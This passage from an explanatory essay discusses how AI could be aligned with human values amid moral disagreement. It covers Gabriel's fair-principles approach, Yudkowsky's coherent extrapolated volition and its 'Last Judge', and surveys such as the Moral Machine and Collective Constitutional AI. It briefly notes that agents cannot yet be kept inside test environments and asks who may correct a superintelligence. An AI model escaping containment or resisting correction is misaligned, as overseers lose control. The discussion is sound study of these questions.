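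All three groups do agree that places in the queue should not be sold. They can also agree on a procedure, such as drawing lots among the three rules, using the winner for two years and then drawing again. Each group has a one in three chance of getting its favourite rule, and none could persuade the other two to accept anything better for itself. If the longest-wait rule wins, groups A and C would both prefer the years-gained rule, but they accept the result because they agreed to the draw and will get another one.

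This works because losing is bearable and temporary. A group that expected to lose permanently, or to lose its basic rights, would have much less reason to take part.

### Fair principles instead of the true morality

Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different moralities can accept as fair, not to find the true morality and program it into machines. He doubts that any existing moral theory is completely right. Even if somebody found one that was, evidence and argument probably wouldn't convince everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building AI around that theory would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel suggests three ways to find fair principles.

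One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, the political philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement that people reach for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate. One person may support them because life is sacred and another because they reduce suffering, and African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought all contain justifications for them. But Gabriel notes that rights not to be harmed have wide support but give an AI little guidance about what to aim for, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance and have less support.

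People can also use the same words for values and still disagree about them. A survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which Gabriel cites, found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these principles mean and whom they apply to. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation.

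Another way is to ask what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's thought experiment in which they don't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects that they would want safe AI, rule out actions that benefit nobody, and probably keep some human control. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off most. These choices are hypothetical, however, and people who do know their beliefs and place in society may not feel bound by them.

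The third way is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting. Economists have proved that every method of combining individual rankings violates at least one very mild condition of reasonableness, and the circle of preferences in the kidney case is a small example of this problem. Gabriel still values democratic procedures because they can make a decision legitimate, which matters more as AI systems make decisions for whole countries.

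All three approaches assume that people are free and equal. Someone who thinks a religious authority or a ruling party should decide rejects that assumption. So even a fair procedure must start from some moral agreement, though far less than agreement on how to live.

Gabriel warns that people may not be able to solve the technical problem first and choose the values later, because the way engineers build a system can affect which values they can put into it. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system to maximise a score, so it suits theories that aim for the greatest total happiness better than theories based on rights that nobody may trade away.

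### Coherent extrapolated volition

Gabriel adds that people have often accepted serious injustices as normal, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality. To avoid that mistake, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that instead of on what people ask for now.

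1. **Separate a wish from a decision.** Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, while his "volition", what he wants in the sense that matters here, is box B.
2. **Extrapolate each person's volition.** The AI models people's minds and predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".
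3. **Record how reliable each prediction is.** A prediction counts for less if it could easily have come out differently, if the person's wishes contradict one another, or if the result would be very hard to explain to the person as they are today.
4. **Look for coherence.** The AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few strongly oppose them.
5. **Let the result revise the method.** The first thing to ask humanity's extrapolated volition is what should replace this procedure, which might turn out to be something quite different.

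The third condition in step 2 is a large part of what excludes immoral wishes. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred were more the person he wishes he were, he would reject the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition.

Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. In a later account on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky argues that a small minority who strongly objected to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because most of humanity would gain little from hurting them in a world with superintelligence.

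Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecake that already exists, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it. Yudkowsky began to doubt such rules before he finished the essay, because he worried that building compromise into the starting method could make that method too hard to replace with something better.

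The proposal appeals to people who disagree about values because it doesn't require them to agree on the answer. The Alignment Forum account compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, and an average would satisfy neither, but both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence. According to the account, though, this is easier before the AI has produced an answer. The scientists also both believe that the electron has one mass, while people in a moral dispute may not believe that there is one right answer.

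This would leave people only one question to settle before a Singularity, a question about method, but it would make the engineers' job much harder. According to the same account, the method is too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI, and it would be better to start with a system that carries out a limited task. Developers can't yet keep their agents inside a test environment, so they are a long way from building an AI that can reliably extrapolate the wishes of eight billion people.

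### If the wishes don't converge

People might still disagree even if they knew everything and thought for a thousand years. Yudkowsky replies that the method doesn't force people's wishes to agree. He says that if humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the AI should report that and stop rather than invent an answer. The Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his later explanation that "coherent" means acting only on the parts that cohere and keeping options open elsewhere.

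He also gives reasons to expect more agreement than today's disputes suggest. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes that more knowledge would correct, and others come from impulses that people wish they didn't have. Hatreds tend to cancel out, because Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other.

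The point about facts is good, but it doesn't apply to every dispute. The three groups in the kidney example could still disagree even if they knew exactly how long each patient had waited, how ill each was and how many years each would gain. The argument about hatred works when two groups hate each other, but not when several large groups all despise the same small one.

If the first attempt produces nothing coherent, Yudkowsky would let programmers try a few other reasonable definitions of what humanity "wants", such as extrapolating further ahead, but not search through many definitions for a result they like. He accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final answers, and doesn't mind as long as each produces a good place to live. That is a large concession, because whoever chose the definition would partly determine the outcome.

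Partial convergence may still be useful. The Alignment Forum account points out that an AI could feed starving people even if humanity never agreed on pizza toppings. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, presents partial moral agreement combined with trade as more promising than everyone reaching the same correct view. A group that wants to preserve the Earth's wilderness and another that wants to settle other planets could both get most of what they want. Trade helps less when one group mainly wants another to stop what it is doing.

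People's wishes could also converge on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people are kind at heart and the other 80% vote to let anyone create and torture conscious beings. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to write a list of rights into the starting method. He thinks he would get at least three wrong if he wrote ten, and that imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and may only approve or stop it.

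The Alignment Forum account illustrates a weakness in that safeguard with the ancient Greeks. If they had built such a system and looked at the result, they might have been horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle and stopped a future better than their own. But if they hadn't looked, a programming error could have killed everyone.

Even the bargaining rules matter. One way to combine people's wishes is to let their representatives negotiate, with a randomly chosen person deciding everything if they reach no deal. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, the rest would choose a heaven for all, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, then without a deal an ordinary person can expect

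0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would do better to hand over the entire future in return for a promise not to create the hell. In 2023, Yudkowsky credited this objection to Thomas Cederborg and accepted it as reason enough not to start from that rule. The kidney lottery resembles the rule but is much safer, because the groups ruled out the worst options before they drew lots. People may therefore need to agree on some prohibitions before they use a fair procedure.

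### What people choose when researchers ask them

Researchers can measure what people want now, though nobody can extrapolate humanity's wishes. The largest early attempt was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million of these decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Across the world, people tended to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

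The strength of those preferences varied between countries, which fell into three broad clusters that the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. Anyone could take part, so the sample was not representative, and college-educated young men were heavily overrepresented. Even the widely shared preferences don't settle what a car should do. For example, a German ethics commission had already decided that cars must not choose between people by age.

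*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a better sample and more ordinary questions. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests that someone might make to a chatbot, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four replies to each. The researchers had selected three of the four replies to represent opposite ends of a scale of values and a balanced position between them.

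The main analysis used two scales, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's choices into a score on each scale, then scored 21 language models on the same requests. People in every country varied widely, although the most common position was near the middle. The models' replies in English fell almost entirely on the side of secular values and personal autonomy.

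The paper summarises the gap by saying that the models match only 41% of human preferences. More exactly, 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models did. This doesn't mean that the other 59% would reject most of what a chatbot tells them. The scoring also relied on another language model, which correctly classified 80% to 91% of the researchers' own examples, depending on the language and scale.

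The result also casts doubt on the usual way of teaching models what people want, which is to ask people to choose between replies that models have written. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies contained one that expressed traditional values, so people who wanted such a reply usually couldn't choose it. A company that trained a model on these choices could easily conclude that people agree more than they do. When the researchers told a model to write four replies with "diverse values", 60% of sets contained a reply that expressed traditional values. They used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

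People can also write the rules themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, an exercise they described in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They split into two groups with different outlooks, but the groups agreed on most statements. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own.

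Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, disability and religion. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics, testers found them about equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. Part of the public's agreement came from the method, because the organisers left out statements that divided the groups. Each participant also voted on only about 34 statements, or 3% of the total.

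### From chatbots to a superintelligence

Disagreement about how chatbots should behave is fairly easy to live with because people can use different ones. A grieving believer can get a reply that mentions faith, while a grieving atheist gets one that doesn't. But a superintelligence with power over armies, courts or the climate couldn't give everyone a separate answer. If it enforced a peace settlement, for example, both sides would have to live under the same terms.

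People taking part in these studies also risked very little. Nobody lost rights or income by being outvoted on a travel tip, and Anthropic could have retrained its model the following week. None of the studies covered who may correct a superintelligence, whether it may overrule an elected government, or what it should do if most of humanity wants something cruel. People might agree less when the stakes are that high, or more if the question is whether to avoid extinction.

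Public consent, which the Statement on Superintelligence requires, is also harder to obtain because most people have little idea what a superintelligent system could do, and experts disagree. Someone who approves a principle such as "treat everyone fairly" has not approved every action that a system far more intelligent than people might take to follow it.

Gabriel proposes a stricter test, that people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. Researchers could apply it to modest systems now. They could let a group choose a rule, use it for a year, and then ask the people it disadvantaged whether they still accept how the group chose it. With a superintelligence, people could use this test only if they could still change the rule when those it disadvantaged said no.
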